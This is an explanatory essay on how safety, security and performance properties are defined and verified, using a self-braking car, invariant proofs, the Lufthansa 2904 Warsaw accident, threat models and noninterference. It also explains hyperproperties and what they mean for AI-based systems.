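# Safety, security and performance properties of systems, and how they apply to AI

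## Systems, properties and the three types of requirement

In systems engineering, a requirement is a condition that the people who commission, build or use a system want it to meet. Engineers commonly sort requirements into safety, security and performance. Safety requirements rule out harmful states, such as a car driving into a wall. Security requirements concern attackers, who may try to corrupt a system's data, read private information or put the system out of service. Performance requirements set levels for speed, cost and resource use. Joseph Sifakis (2023) draws this division in *Testing System Intelligence*, where he considers which properties of AI systems can be tested rigorously. The terms come from a tradition in which engineers deliberately designed each part of a system's behaviour. AI systems get much of their behaviour from data, so each term needs a precise definition before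 anyone applies it to them.

### A car, its environment and its states

A system is the set of parts an engineer chooses to consider together, and its environment is everything else that affects it. For example, in a car that brakes automatically for obstacles, a camera takes pictures of the road ahead. A neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from training on examples, uses each picture to estimate the distance to the nearest obstacle. A controller, an ordinary program, applies the brakes if the estimate is below a threshold. The system consists of the camera, network, controller, brakes and bodywork, while the obstacle, road surface and weather are part of the environment.

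Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, instead draw the system boundary around the part that makes the decisions and count the vehicle itself as that part's "internal environment". Neither choice is wrong, but the meaning of a claim about "the system" depends on the boundary. For example, if a car has a flawless controller and worn-out brakes, the claim that the system has no faults is true of the controller but false of the whole car.

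Researchers have built cars much like this one in simulators. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, combine a learned pedestrian detector with a rule-based brake controller. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system in which a radar detects objects and a neural network uses the camera image to classify them as pedestrians or not. SMIRK is meant for rural roads. Such a limit is part of a system's operational design domain, the conditions its makers design it for, such as road types, speeds, weather and traffic rules.

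The state of a system is the values of all its variables at one moment. For the braking car, two variables are enough, its speed in metres per second and the gap to the obstacle in metres. A real car has many more, such as steering angle and brake temperature, and an engineer who leaves them out may have to add them later. A run, also called a trace, is one execution of the system, described as a sequence of states. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport models programs the same way in *The Computer Science of Concurrency*, and says he has found this "the most generally useful model of computation".

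A car moves continuously, but its controller receives a new distance estimate only at intervals, so each step of a run can correspond to a new estimate. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) has a specification of this form, in which perception delivers an estimate at a fixed frequency and the car brakes at full force once the estimate falls below a threshold.

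How large the threshold has to be is a matter of school physics. Wang, Li and Sifakis (2020), in *Safe and efficient collision avoidance control for autonomous vehicles*, give the distance a car needs to stop from speed V, if it slows at a constant rate b, as

B(V) = V² / (2b)

and they count a speed as safe when B(V) is no larger than the free distance ahead. Suppose the car can slow by 8 metres per second every second. From 20 metres per second (72 km/h) it needs 400/16 = 25 metres to stop. From half that speed it needs 6.25 metres, a quarter as much.

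Suppose the threshold is 30 metres, the camera takes ten pictures a second, and the brakes act without delay. At 20 metres per second, the car covers 2 metres between pictures. Writing each state as (speed, gap), a good run goes (20, 33), (20, 31), (20, 29), at which point the car starts to brake, and ends at (0, 4), with the car stopped 4 metres from the obstacle. In a bad run, the network misses the obstacle in the pictures taken at 29, 27 and 25 metres and reports it only at 23. The car brakes as hard as it can but still hits the obstacle at about 5.7 metres per second, or 20 km/h. The 5-metre buffer between the threshold and the braking distance allows for two missed pictures here, so the crash happens because the network misses a third, which brings the wrong output to three tenths of a second.

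### From a requirement to a property

"The car must not run into things" is a requirement in the words of the people who want it. A property is a condition that a system either satisfies or violates. Formally, it is the set of allowed runs, and a system has the property if every run it can produce is in the set. For the braking car, one property is "the gap is never zero while the speed is above zero." The good run above is in this set but the bad run is not, and one such run is enough to show that the car lacks the property.

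Whether a system meets a requirement also depends on the world around it. Bennaceur and colleagues use an older scheme for this, from Zave and Jackson, which separates the requirement R (what people want to be true), the specification S (what the machine has to do) and the domain assumptions D (what engineers take to be true of the environment anyway). The hoped-for relation is

D, S ⊨ R

or in words: wherever the assumptions hold, a machine that meets its specification brings about what people want. For the braking car, R is that it hits nothing. S is that it brakes at full force once the obstacle is closer than 30 metres. D includes a dry road, clear air and an obstacle that stands still. On ice, where the car might slow by only 2 metres per second every second, the braking distance from 20 metres per second grows to 100 metres. The car then does everything in its specification and crashes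 anyway.

Bennaceur and colleagues searched for failures of this relation by generating driving scenes in a simulator. Their car failed to brake properly for some children (who look small in the picture), for some pedestrians crossing from left to right, and in some bad weather. They count a failure as valid only if the scene fits the assumptions, and they take a crash in extreme fog as a sign that someone should have stated the assumptions more tightly. Some such distinction is unavoidable, since no car works everywhere. But a manufacturer who may change the assumptions after each crash can make any car meet any requirement, so the assumptions have to be written down before the test.

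### A rule for claims, and three definitions

Before giving his list, Sifakis sets the rule that anyone who ascribes a property to a system must supply "its rigorous definition and usable validation criteria allowing its falsification". It must be clear what the property is and what observation would prove the claim wrong. He dismisses claims without such criteria as "just technically irrelevant chatter".

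The claim "This car is safe" fails the rule, but it would pass if restated as "On a dry road, at up to 20 metres per second, this car never hits a stationary obstacle", because one recorded collision under those conditions would refute the new claim. In some cases, such as a program that sorts pictures into cats and dogs, Sifakis accepts a human judge in place of a formula, provided that the judge applies unambiguous and justifiable criteria.

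A system has a safety property if it "will never reach 'bad states' characterized by explicit conditions on its variables". It has a security property if it "is resilient to attacks that threaten data integrity, privacy and system availability". Performance properties "characterize technical and economic criteria concerning the resources and their exploitation".

The three definitions are not equally precise. The safety definition can be expressed exactly in terms of states and runs. Once an engineer has named the variables and written down the condition, any other engineer can check a recorded run against it. The security definition involves a person with bad intentions, whom the braking car's two variables don't represent. The performance definition concerns resources, but leaves the engineer to choose the quantity and the level.

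Sifakis neither argues for the list nor cites a source for it. It is one author's formulation of a common engineering habit, which also appears when Sifakis and Harel mention in passing hazards to "the safety, the security, or the performance of the system". Other lists exist. Borg and colleagues use the eight quality characteristics of the standard ISO/IEC 25010, and Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, lists "usefulness" in place of performance.

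### One requirement of each type

We already have a safety requirement for the braking car: *within the operational design domain, the gap is never zero while the speed is above zero.* SMIRK's published safety requirement is instead that the system starts emergency braking "if and only if collision with a pedestrian on collision course is imminent". The "only if" is there to prevent what Borg and colleagues call ghost braking, an emergency stop for a pedestrian who does not exist. They judge that ghost braking can be fatal and that the driver has no chance to counteract it, whereas a driver can still brake for a pedestrian the system has missed.

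The two-variable model of the car cannot fully express that danger. If a lorry runs into the back of a car that stopped for no reason, the car still satisfied its safety property throughout, because the forward gap never reached zero. A safety property covers only the bad states that someone has specified, so to rule out this accident an engineer has to add a variable for the gap to the vehicle behind and a second bad state.

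SMIRK provides no example of a security requirement, because its designers followed an automotive safety standard that excludes deliberate attacks and so gave security a low priority. A security requirement for the braking car might read: *an attacker who can send radio messages to the car, but cannot touch its hardware, never gets the controller to accept a false distance.* The requirement has to specify what the attacker can do. Otherwise nobody could test the claim, because some attacker, such as one with tools and an hour alone with the car, can defeat almost any car. One successful attack within the stated limits refutes the claim.

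A performance requirement is the easiest to write: *the network processes at least ten pictures a second on the computer installed in the car.* Borg and colleagues require the same rate of SMIRK in its simulator, and checking it takes only a clock. Under the same heading, they also require the network to identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%. People who train neural networks usually mean this kind of accuracy by "performance", but it fits poorly with Sifakis's definition, in which the word concerns resources.

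### Verification and testing

Engineers gather evidence for such claims by proof or by testing. Researchers in formal methods use "verification" to mean proof. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the usual procedure, in which a verification program takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and returns yes or no. A no typically comes with a counterexample, a run that violates the property. In testing, someone chooses inputs, runs the system or a simulation of it on them, and lets an oracle (a program or a human expert) decide whether each run satisfied the property. A proof covers every run of the model, including runs nobody has observed, but it applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. Because testing covers only the runs somebody tried, it can refute a claim that something never happens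 but cannot establish one. In the standard used for SMIRK, however, "verification" means testing against hazardous situations that the engineers already know, and "validation" means looking for the ones they do not.

### Why nobody writes the network's behaviour down

The controller in the braking car essentially follows one rule, which is to brake if the estimated gap is below 30 metres. A programmer wrote that rule and another programmer can read it. The network contains no such rule. Its input is a picture, and a colour picture of one million points is a list of three million numbers. A hand-written rule would have to identify which lists show an obstacle, including a child in a raincoat, a man on crutches at dusk and a mattress that has fallen off a van. Any driver can tell these from an empty road, but none can state how in terms of three million numbers.

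So engineers train a network on examples. They collect pictures together with the correct answers, run the pictures through the network, whose internal numbers start out more or less arbitrary, and repeatedly adjust those numbers to bring the output closer to the answers. The result is a learned component, meaning a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. Anyone with access can inspect its internal numbers, but it is hard to predict from them what the car will do about the mattress.

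There are two separate difficulties. People cannot easily predict what the network does, and nobody has a full statement of what it *should* do, against which to compare its behaviour. Seshia and colleagues consider a module that distinguishes humans from other objects and ask, "What is the specification for such a module?" They have no ready answer, and *VERIFAI* (2019), a paper on a software toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, describes writing a specification for perception components as "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

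They avoid the second difficulty by specifying the whole car instead of the network. They can state precisely that the car must keep a minimum distance from every object while it moves, without mentioning pictures or training. Sifakis's definition of safety still applies to a car with a learned component because his bad states are conditions on the car's variables, whatever parts the car contains. The engineers who build the network still need a target for it, but the targets they can write allow a rate of error, whereas the requirement on the car must always hold. Borg and colleagues, for example, allow SMIRK's pedestrian-detection network to miss up to 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.

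## Safety properties: never reaching a bad state

The requirement that the braking car never hits an obstacle is a safety property, a class that computer scientists first defined for software. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) looked for a way to prove the correctness of programs in which several processes run at once, because their steps can interleave in too many orders to test them all. This required proving two kinds of statement, each with its own method. A safety property "states that something will not happen", and a liveness property "states that something must happen".

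Lamport's example is a buffer with room for b messages. One process puts messages in and another takes them out. The safety property is that no process ever puts a message into a full buffer or takes one from an empty buffer, so the number n of messages always satisfies 0 ≤ n ≤ b. In this sense of safety, a bad state is any state that the programmer wants to rule out, even if reaching it would hurt nobody, as in this example.

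### The formal definition

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned Lamport's phrases into exact conditions. They treat every run as an infinite sequence of states, and a run that ends counts as repeating its last state forever. (The braking car's good run therefore ends with (0, 4), (0, 4) and so on.) A set P of allowed runs is a safety property if, for every run σ,

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every β

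where σᵢ is the first i states of σ and β is any infinite sequence of states that might follow them. In other words, every run that breaks the rule has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. Once the car has reached a gap of zero at 5.7 metres per second, it has hit the obstacle, whatever it does next.

The continuations β include physically impossible sequences. Suppose the car is 5 metres from a wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second. Braking can't prevent a crash, but the car has not yet violated the property, because the definition allows a continuation in which the car is stationary in the next state. The car violates the property only when it hits the wall. An engineer who also wants to exclude states from which a crash is unavoidable needs a stronger condition, and the proof below uses one.

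The definition is also slightly broader than Sifakis's "bad states". One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is first-come-first-serve, where the bad thing is serving a request before an older one. A single state may not show this, because it depends on the order in which the requests arrived. If the engineer adds a variable that records the order, the bad thing becomes a bad state.

### Liveness, and how the two combine

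A property P is a liveness property if no finite beginning can rule it out. Formally, every finite sequence of states α has a continuation β such that αβ is in P. One example is "the car eventually reaches its destination". A car that has stood in a car park for a week may still arrive, so no finite recording can refute the claim. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives this as a reason to concentrate on safety, because one concrete counterexample refutes a safety property, whereas refuting a liveness property takes a formal argument, for instance that the program is stuck in a loop.

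Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "The car reaches its destination within an hour" is a safety property because, once an hour has passed without an arrival, nothing later in the run can undo the violation. Corso and colleagues give a similar example of a safety property, in which a vehicle gets within 10 feet of its goal in the next 100 seconds. Most things that people want a machine to do have a deadline, even if it is unwritten, so engineers can often replace a liveness requirement with a safety requirement that they can test.

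Many requirements combine safety and liveness, such as "the car arrives, and hits nothing on the way". Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For the proof, given any property P, let P̄ be the set of runs whose every finite beginning can be extended to a run in P. This is a safety property, and it contains P. Let the liveness property L be the set of all runs except those in P̄ but not in P. The runs in both P̄ and L are then exactly the runs in P.

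L is a liveness property if every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If a beginning has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, all its continuations fall outside P̄ and are therefore in L.

The theorem alone is weaker evidence for the division than it looks, since the same paper proves that every property is also the intersection of two *liveness* properties, as long as the system has more than one state. The better reason for separating safety from liveness is Lamport's original one, that they need different proofs. To prove that something eventually happens, a programmer typically finds a quantity that keeps decreasing but cannot do so forever, such as the number of junctions left on the route. To prove that something never happens, the programmer finds an invariant, a condition that holds in every state the system can reach.

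### Proving that the car stops in time

Let d be the gap to the obstacle, v the speed, and a the rate at which the car slows under full braking (the b of the earlier formula). The proof rests on the quantity

d − v²/(2a)

which stays constant while the car brakes. To see why, consider a very short time t. The gap shrinks by vt. The speed falls by at, so v² falls by 2avt (plus a term in t² that vanishes as t gets shorter), and v²/(2a) falls by vt. Both parts of the expression have gone down by the same amount, so the difference has not changed. When the car stops, v is zero and the difference is simply the gap that remains. If the difference is zero or more when braking starts, the car therefore stops in time.

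Suppose the braking deceleration a is 7 metres per second every second, slightly less than assumed before. At 14 metres per second, the stopping distance v²/(2a) is 196/14 = 14 metres. A car that starts to brake with 16 metres to go stops 2 metres short.

The car also needs time to react. Suppose its controller makes a decision every half second and the brakes act at once. At 14 metres per second the car covers 7 metres between decisions, so it needs 7 + 14 = 21 metres. The controller's rule can be to keep that speed if the gap is at least 21 metres, and otherwise to brake fully until the car stops. From a gap of 30 metres, the car goes through (14, 30), (14, 23) and (14, 16), then brakes and stops at (0, 2).

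A safety claim is about every run of a program, so checking one run proves little. Lamport proves such a claim by showing that a condition holds at the start and that, if it holds before any step of the program, it still holds afterwards. The condition therefore holds throughout every run, however long.

The obvious condition to try is the safety property itself, "the gap is not zero while the car is moving". The second step fails. The state (14, 1) satisfies the condition, and a moment later the car has crashed. Someone has to find a stronger condition that excludes such doomed states, and here it is

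d ≥ v²/(2a)

Assume that the car starts in a state where this holds. There are three cases to check:

- If the controller keeps going, the gap was at least 21 metres. Half a second later it is at least 14 metres, which is the braking distance, so the condition still holds.
- If the controller brakes, d − v²/(2a) stays constant. It was zero or more before, so it still is.
- If the car stands still, nothing changes.

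The condition is therefore an invariant. It also implies the safety property, because v²/(2a) is positive whenever the car is moving, so the gap must be positive too. The argument covers infinitely many runs without any test drives.

Researchers have had computers check proofs of this kind. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) sets out a logic for systems that combine program steps with continuous motion. In one of its formulas, a car at position x that brakes for a stoplight at position m stays before the light if and only if v² ≤ 2b(m − x), the same inequality as above. The logic also has a rule for the motion between decisions, by which an inequality that holds at the start keeps holding if its rate of change has the right sign throughout. This rule is a general form of the short-time argument above, and *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) applies it to a braking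 proof.

*Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) applies the method to a more realistic design, in which a safety controller supervises an ordinary driving program. The safety controller passes on the program's commands as long as the car could still stop in time, and otherwise brakes. In one example, it does not intervene for 4.15 seconds and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The invariant is that the distance ahead never falls below the minimum safe distance. The proof does not depend on how engineers build the driving program. It also holds for infinitely many variants of the car, because it uses symbols for the braking rate and similar quantities.

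### What the proof assumes

The proof holds for a real car only if several assumptions are true. The first, which is stated in the proof, is that the car starts in a state that satisfies the invariant. As the 2022 paper points out, no controller can guarantee safety if the starting state already violates the safety condition.

The obstacle also has to stand still. The car needs half a second to react and two seconds to brake, and a cyclist approaching at 4 metres per second covers 10 metres in that time. The road has to be dry, as the earlier example of ice showed.

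The detection also has to be correct. The proof uses the true gap d, but the controller receives only the network's estimate, so wrong estimates can still cause a crash like the one in the earlier bad run.

### Hazards and acceptable risk

Engineers who certify machines use the word "safety" differently. The International Electrotechnical Commission's guide to IEC 61508, its general standard for electronic systems on which people's safety depends, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk" of physical injury or damage to people's health (IEC, 2004). A machine that might hurt someone can still be safe in this sense if the risk is low enough.

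A related standard, reproduced in Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary*, defines a hazard as a potential source of damage and risk as a combination of the damage's probability and severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, which gives the expected harm. *Definitions and Terminology* traces this definition of risk to a 1711 paper by the mathematician Abraham De Moivre. On this measure, a yearly chance of one in a thousand of killing one person is the same risk as a yearly chance of one in a million of killing a thousand. Measuring the machine cannot settle whether the two are equally acceptable, because that also depends on what society values. IEC 61508, as quoted in Johnson's *IEC 61508 (Definitions)*, defines tolerable risk as risk that is accepted in a context "based on the current values of society".

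The IEC's example is a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover. Engineers first carry out a hazard analysis to find out what could hurt the person who cleans the blade. They then define a safety function that switches off the motor and stops the blade within one second when someone lifts the cover by 5 millimetres or more. Next, they assess the risk, based on how badly an accident could injure the cleaner, from a bruise to the loss of a hand, and how often cleaners lift the cover, from less than once a month to many times a day. The worse the injury and the more frequent the exposure, the more certain the engineers must be that the safety function works. IEC 61508 defines four levels of certainty, called safety integrity levels, and the example requires level 2. Under ISO 26262, which adapts IEC 61508 to road vehicles, engineers also assess whether the driver could still control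 the situation.

"The cover is never open by 5 millimetres for more than a second while the blade turns" is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, and one recording of a violation can refute it. The integrity level is a claim about how likely the property is to hold in use. A single accident does not refute that claim, since accidents can happen even when the probability of failure is very low. Engineers have to estimate this probability with the statistics covered in a later section.

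The formal definition does not distinguish violations by severity or frequency. A bump at walking pace and a crash at motorway speed both count, whether they happen once a day or once a century. A carmaker deciding whether to spend money on better brakes or a better camera needs to know how severe and how frequent the violations are, and gets this from the risk assessment. But a risk figure depends on a list of hazards that somebody has drawn up, estimates of how often people meet them, and a judgement about what society tolerates. Honest engineers can disagree about all three, but they will soon agree on whether a recorded gap reached zero while the car was moving. Most safety-critical projects need both a hazard analysis to identify the bad states and a formal property to define them precisely enough to check.

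### Reliability and correctness

Nancy Leveson, an engineer who studies accidents, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* that neither safety nor reliability implies the other. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and under given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses.

Her main example of an unsafe system with reliable parts is the Mars Polar Lander. When the spacecraft's legs unfolded during the descent, they gave off spurious signals, as expected for legs of that kind. The software's engineers had been told that such signals would indicate a landing, so the software shut down the engines, and the craft fell to the surface. The legs and the software had both met their requirements, so making either more reliable would not have helped. Similarly, if a driver presses the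 brake pedal too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed.

A system can also be safe but unreliable. For example, a car's camera might break down every week, but nobody gets hurt because the controller brings the car gently to a halt at the roadside each time. The two aims sometimes conflict. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure, which may cause more damage.

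Leveson's separation of safety from reliability depends on incomplete requirements. If the lander's specification had included "do not crash", the crash would have made the lander as a whole both unreliable and unsafe. Even so, engineers can't expect a system to become safe just because they make each part more dependable, which is the habit Leveson criticises. She told MIT News that the habit comes from a time when engineers could test simpler electromechanical systems exhaustively and remove the design errors before anyone used them, which left broken parts as the main cause of accidents. Exhaustive testing is no longer possible for systems with large amounts of software.

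Correctness is closer to the formal notion of safety, and it came first. In a retrospective, Lamport recalls that his two classes of property grew out of Robert Floyd's 1967 work on programs that take an input, compute and stop. Floyd proved *partial correctness*, which means that if the program starts with a proper input and stops, its output is right. He proved separately that the program does stop. Few of the programs that interested Lamport were supposed to stop, so he needed more general notions.

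Partial correctness is a safety property in which the bad thing is stopping with a wrong answer. A route planner that computes forever is therefore partially correct. A planner that sends drivers over a collapsed bridge is also partially correct if its specification was to find the shortest route on last year's map and that route crosses the bridge. Correctness means meeting a specification, which doesn't guarantee that anyone is safe.

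### The car that never moves

The braking car's safety property is that the gap is never zero while the speed is above zero. A car that never moves satisfies this property because its speed is never above zero. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* makes the same point about its stoplight formula, which holds for any controller that keeps the car parked. Leveson gives the more extreme example that the surest way to avoid setting off a nuclear bomb by accident is not to build one.

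A safety property cannot require anything to happen, and Alpern and Schneider list this among its basic features. The remedy is to state separately that the car must arrive, with or without a deadline, and to judge a design against both requirements. A manufacturer that reports only how well the car meets the safety property could improve its figures by making the car drive more cautiously.

Standing still can also cause harm. *Engineering a Safer World* gives the example of automatic train doors, which must not open unless the train has stopped at a platform. Doors that never open satisfy that rule but would trap passengers in a fire, so a second safety rule requires the doors to open anywhere in an emergency. A car parked in the fast lane of a motorway also calls for a second rule, as ghost braking did.

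### Lufthansa flight 2904

On 14 September 1993, an Airbus A320 on a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. Computer scientists often cite the accident as a case where software met its specification while the aircraft was in danger. The Polish investigators' report, transcribed by the University of Bielefeld (1996), largely supports this account.

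After touchdown, an A320 slows with wheel brakes, ground spoilers and thrust reversers. The spoilers are panels on the wings that reduce lift and so press the wheels onto the runway, and the reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. The automatic systems allowed the reversers to deploy only when the shock absorbers on both main landing gears were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each. They allowed the spoilers to deploy under the same condition, or when the wheels on both sides turned faster than 72 knots (about 133 km/h). The crew could not override these conditions.

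Such a lock-out is justified because a reverser that opens in flight can make an aircraft uncontrollable. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, explains in *Boeing 767-300ER* that before the loss of a Lauda Air jet, testers had opened a reverser in flight only at low speed with the engines idling, and so had missed the most dangerous conditions.

The Warsaw crew expected sudden changes in the wind and flew about 20 knots faster than normal. They also had a strong tailwind, and banked to the right against the crosswind. The right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The left touched down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Neither condition could be met in those nine seconds, so the spoilers and reversers did not deploy.

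The property "spoilers and reversers never deploy in the air" held throughout the flight. The lock-out relied on the correct assumption that an aircraft with both shock absorbers compressed is on the ground. But the landing relied on the converse, that an aircraft on the ground has both shock absorbers compressed. This was false for nine seconds, at least if one wheel on the runway counts as being on the ground. Reversers that never opened would also have satisfied the lock-out property. The missing requirement was that they open soon enough after touchdown.

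The braking formula gives a rough idea of the delay's effect. When the left gear touched, the aircraft was moving at about 79 metres per second with 1,275 metres of runway left. The investigators put its average deceleration at about 2.1 metres per second squared. At that rate, it needed almost 1,500 metres to stop. In terms of the proof above, d − v²/(2a) was already negative when the systems released the spoilers and reversers.

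The investigators nevertheless named the crew's decisions as the cause. The tailwind was well above the aircraft's limit of 10 knots, and the pilots could still have abandoned the landing and tried again. The investigators listed the design of the braking systems as a factor that affected what the crew could do. Their report is inconsistent about the wheel brakes. In its account of the landing, the brakes depend on a wheel speed of 72 knots, but in its technical description they do not use this condition and have a different threshold.

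A rule that opened the thrust reversers as soon as any wheel touched the runway would have helped in Warsaw, but it would also open them on an aircraft that touched down on one wheel and bounced back into the air. To write a better rule, the engineers would first have had to decide whether an aircraft counts as "on the ground" when one wheel is on the runway and its wings still carry much of its weight.

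## Security properties: resisting an attacker

A security property has to hold even when somebody is trying to break it, unlike in the Warsaw accident, where nobody wanted the Airbus to run off the runway. An engineer who states a security property therefore has to describe the attacker as well as the system.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers usually distinguish three aims. A United States statute defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on access to information and its disclosure, integrity as guarding against its improper modification or destruction, and availability as ensuring timely and reliable access to it. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, had already sorted violations into unauthorised release of information, modification of information and denial of use.

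Each aim can fail separately in the braking car. An attacker breaches confidentiality by copying the manufacturer's secret braking software out of the car's memory, though the car still brakes as well as before. An attacker breaches integrity by changing the braking threshold from 30 metres to 3, and availability by flooding the controller with so many radio messages that it has no time to read the distance estimates.

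Sifakis's definition, quoted earlier, has "privacy" instead of confidentiality. The two overlap, and the statute counts the protection of personal privacy as part of confidentiality. But confidentiality applies to any information with restricted access, whereas privacy concerns people's control over information about themselves. The theft of the braking software breaches confidentiality without affecting anyone's privacy. If the manufacturer has authorised access to the cars' location records and uses them to work out which drivers visit a cancer clinic, those drivers lose some privacy even though no access restriction is breached.

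In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis uses the three classical terms and treats a privacy breach as a failure of access control. That description fits stolen data but not the clinic example. Confidentiality is easier to define formally than privacy, because an engineer only has to specify who may learn what.

### Threat models

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker knows, can do and wants. How secure a system is depends on the threat model. For example, suppose a car installs software from anyone who sends the right six-digit code by radio. An attacker who drives past and has time for only ten guesses has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting the code right, but one who parks next to the car and can keep guessing needs at most a million attempts.

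Now suppose the car compares the digits from left to right and stops at the first wrong one, so it takes slightly longer to refuse a code when more of the leading digits are right. An attacker with an accurate clock can then find each digit separately in at most ten attempts, and the whole code in at most 60. The same car can be secure or insecure depending on how long the attacker stays and whether the attacker has a clock.

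Researchers call running time, power consumption and similar sources of information side channels. *Formalization of Security* (Barthe, 2026), a survey of machine-checked security proofs, describes how to include them in a formal claim. The engineer writes down a leakage model, which lists what each kind of instruction reveals, and then proves that the leakage does not depend on secrets. In a popular version, the "constant-time" policy, the attacker learns which branches the program takes and which memory addresses it uses. The car's code check violates this policy because where it stops depends on the secret code. A check that always compares all six digits can satisfy the policy, but the proof would not cover an attacker who measures the chip's power consumption.

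Some threat models assume a powerful attacker. One proof in Barthe's survey concerns a computer that runs several customers' programs in separate partitions. It assumes that the attacker runs a program in a different partition from the victim's and controls both the scheduler, which decides whose program runs next, and the rule for which data stay in the fast memory that the programs share.

Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, argue that different organisations need different kinds of security. They propose first finding out what a community of users needs, then expressing those needs as a formal requirement, modelling the system, and proving that the model meets the requirement, which is the only purely mathematical step.

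### Two harmless runs that reveal a secret

Integrity and availability requirements can often be written as sets of allowed runs, like the properties in the last section, but confidentiality requirements generally cannot. Suppose a parked car answers any nearby phone's query with a status bit, 0 or 1, and the owner wants to hide whether the alarm is on. In one run, the alarm is off and the car replies 0. In another, the alarm is on and the car replies 1.

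Neither run on its own shows a leak. A car that always replies 0 could have produced the run with the alarm off, and a car that always replies 1 could have produced the run with the alarm on. Neither car's reply reveals the alarm setting. But if one car produces both runs, a thief who knows how it works can tell from the reply whether the alarm is on.

This example is enough to prove that no set of allowed runs can express the requirement. Write each run as (alarm, reply) and consider three cars:

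- Car A always replies 0. Its runs are (off, 0) and (on, 0).
- Car B always replies 1. Its runs are (off, 1) and (on, 1).
- Car C replies 1 if the alarm is on and 0 if it is off. Its runs are (off, 0) and (on, 1).

Cars A and B keep the secret, so a set of allowed runs would have to include all four of their runs. Both of Car C's runs are among those four, so Car C would also satisfy the property, even though it leaks the secret.

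### Noninterference

Cars A and B achieve what Goguen and Meseguer call noninterference. In the plain definition given by SRI, the research institute where they worked, one party does not interfere with another if none of the first party's actions can influence what the second sees afterwards.

For the formal version, let w be a sequence of commands, each labelled with the user who gave it, and let out(w, u) be what user u sees after w. Let w − G be the same sequence without the commands from a group of users G. Then G does not interfere with a group H if

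out(w, u) = out(w − G, u)

for every sequence w and every user u in H. In the example, G is the owner and H is the thief. Let w be "the owner switches the alarm on, the thief sends a query". With Car C, the thief sees a 1. Without the owner's command the alarm stays off and the thief sees a 0, so the owner interferes with the thief. With Car A, the thief sees a 0 either way.

The guarantee covers only what the function "out" includes. Goguen and Meseguer assume that this is everything the system shows a user, and they do not model what users learn in other ways. If the engineer leaves the timing of replies out of the function, a system can satisfy noninterference and still leak secrets to someone who measures that timing. The approach also does not cover secrets that people infer by combining information they are allowed to have.

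In other cases noninterference is too strict. When the car with the six-digit code rejects a guess, the sender learns that the guess is not the right code, so the reply depends on the secret. But one rejection only reduces the possibilities from 1,000,000 to 999,999, which reveals about 0.0000014 bits of information. Car C reveals one bit if the alarm is as likely to be on as off. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) covers formal languages that can express more permissive requirements, including declassification, which permits the release of specified information, and quantitative noninterference, which limits how much information gets out.

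### Hyperproperties and k-safety

Since a leak can depend on how runs compare, a formal definition of confidentiality has to refer to all of a system's runs together. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, model a system as the set T of its runs. T satisfies an ordinary property P if every run in T is in P, or

T ⊆ P

A hyperproperty **H** is a set of sets of runs, which amounts to a list of the systems it allows. T satisfies it if T is on the list:

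T ∈ **H**

The hyperproperty for the alarm contains Cars A and B but not Car C. Every ordinary property P has an equivalent hyperproperty, the set of all subsets of P.

Any requirement on a set of runs is a hyperproperty, so knowing that a requirement is one doesn't help to prove or refute it. Clarkson and Schneider define a more manageable class, called k-safety. A hyperproperty is k-safety if, whenever a system violates it, finite beginnings of at most k runs are enough to show the violation, however those runs continue and whatever other runs the system has. Ordinary safety properties are the case k = 1. For example, one recorded collision refutes "the car never hits an obstacle". The alarm requirement is an example of the case k = 2.

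Some requirements need more runs. *Hyper Hoare Logic* (2023) gives transitivity as an example with k = 3. If a route planner compares two routes per run, it takes three runs to show that the planner ranks the motorway above the coast road, the coast road above the mountain pass, and the mountain pass above the motorway. Clarkson and Schneider's example is a secret split into k shares, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. If each run outputs one share, it takes k runs to show that the system reveals the secret.

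They also prove that a k-safety hyperproperty of one system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies of that system running side by side. For the alarm, an engineer can model two copies of the car that receive the same query, one with the alarm on and one with it off. The bad state is one in which their replies differ, and the engineer can look for an invariant that excludes it, as in the braking proof.

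Goguen and Meseguer developed a related technique called unwinding, in which the engineer shows that if an observer cannot distinguish two states, the observer still cannot distinguish them after one more step. Barthe reports that researchers have used a computer to check proofs of a form of noninterference for seL4, the core of an operating system.

Some confidentiality requirements are not k-safety properties. Some systems make unpredictable choices, so two runs may differ in their public events even if the secret has no influence. Generalised noninterference allows for this by requiring that, for any two runs, the system also has a third with the secret inputs of one and the public events of the other. *Software Verification of Hyperproperties Beyond k-Safety* (2022) points out that this requirement is not k-safety for any k. A tester who has not yet seen the third run cannot conclude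 that it doesn't exist.

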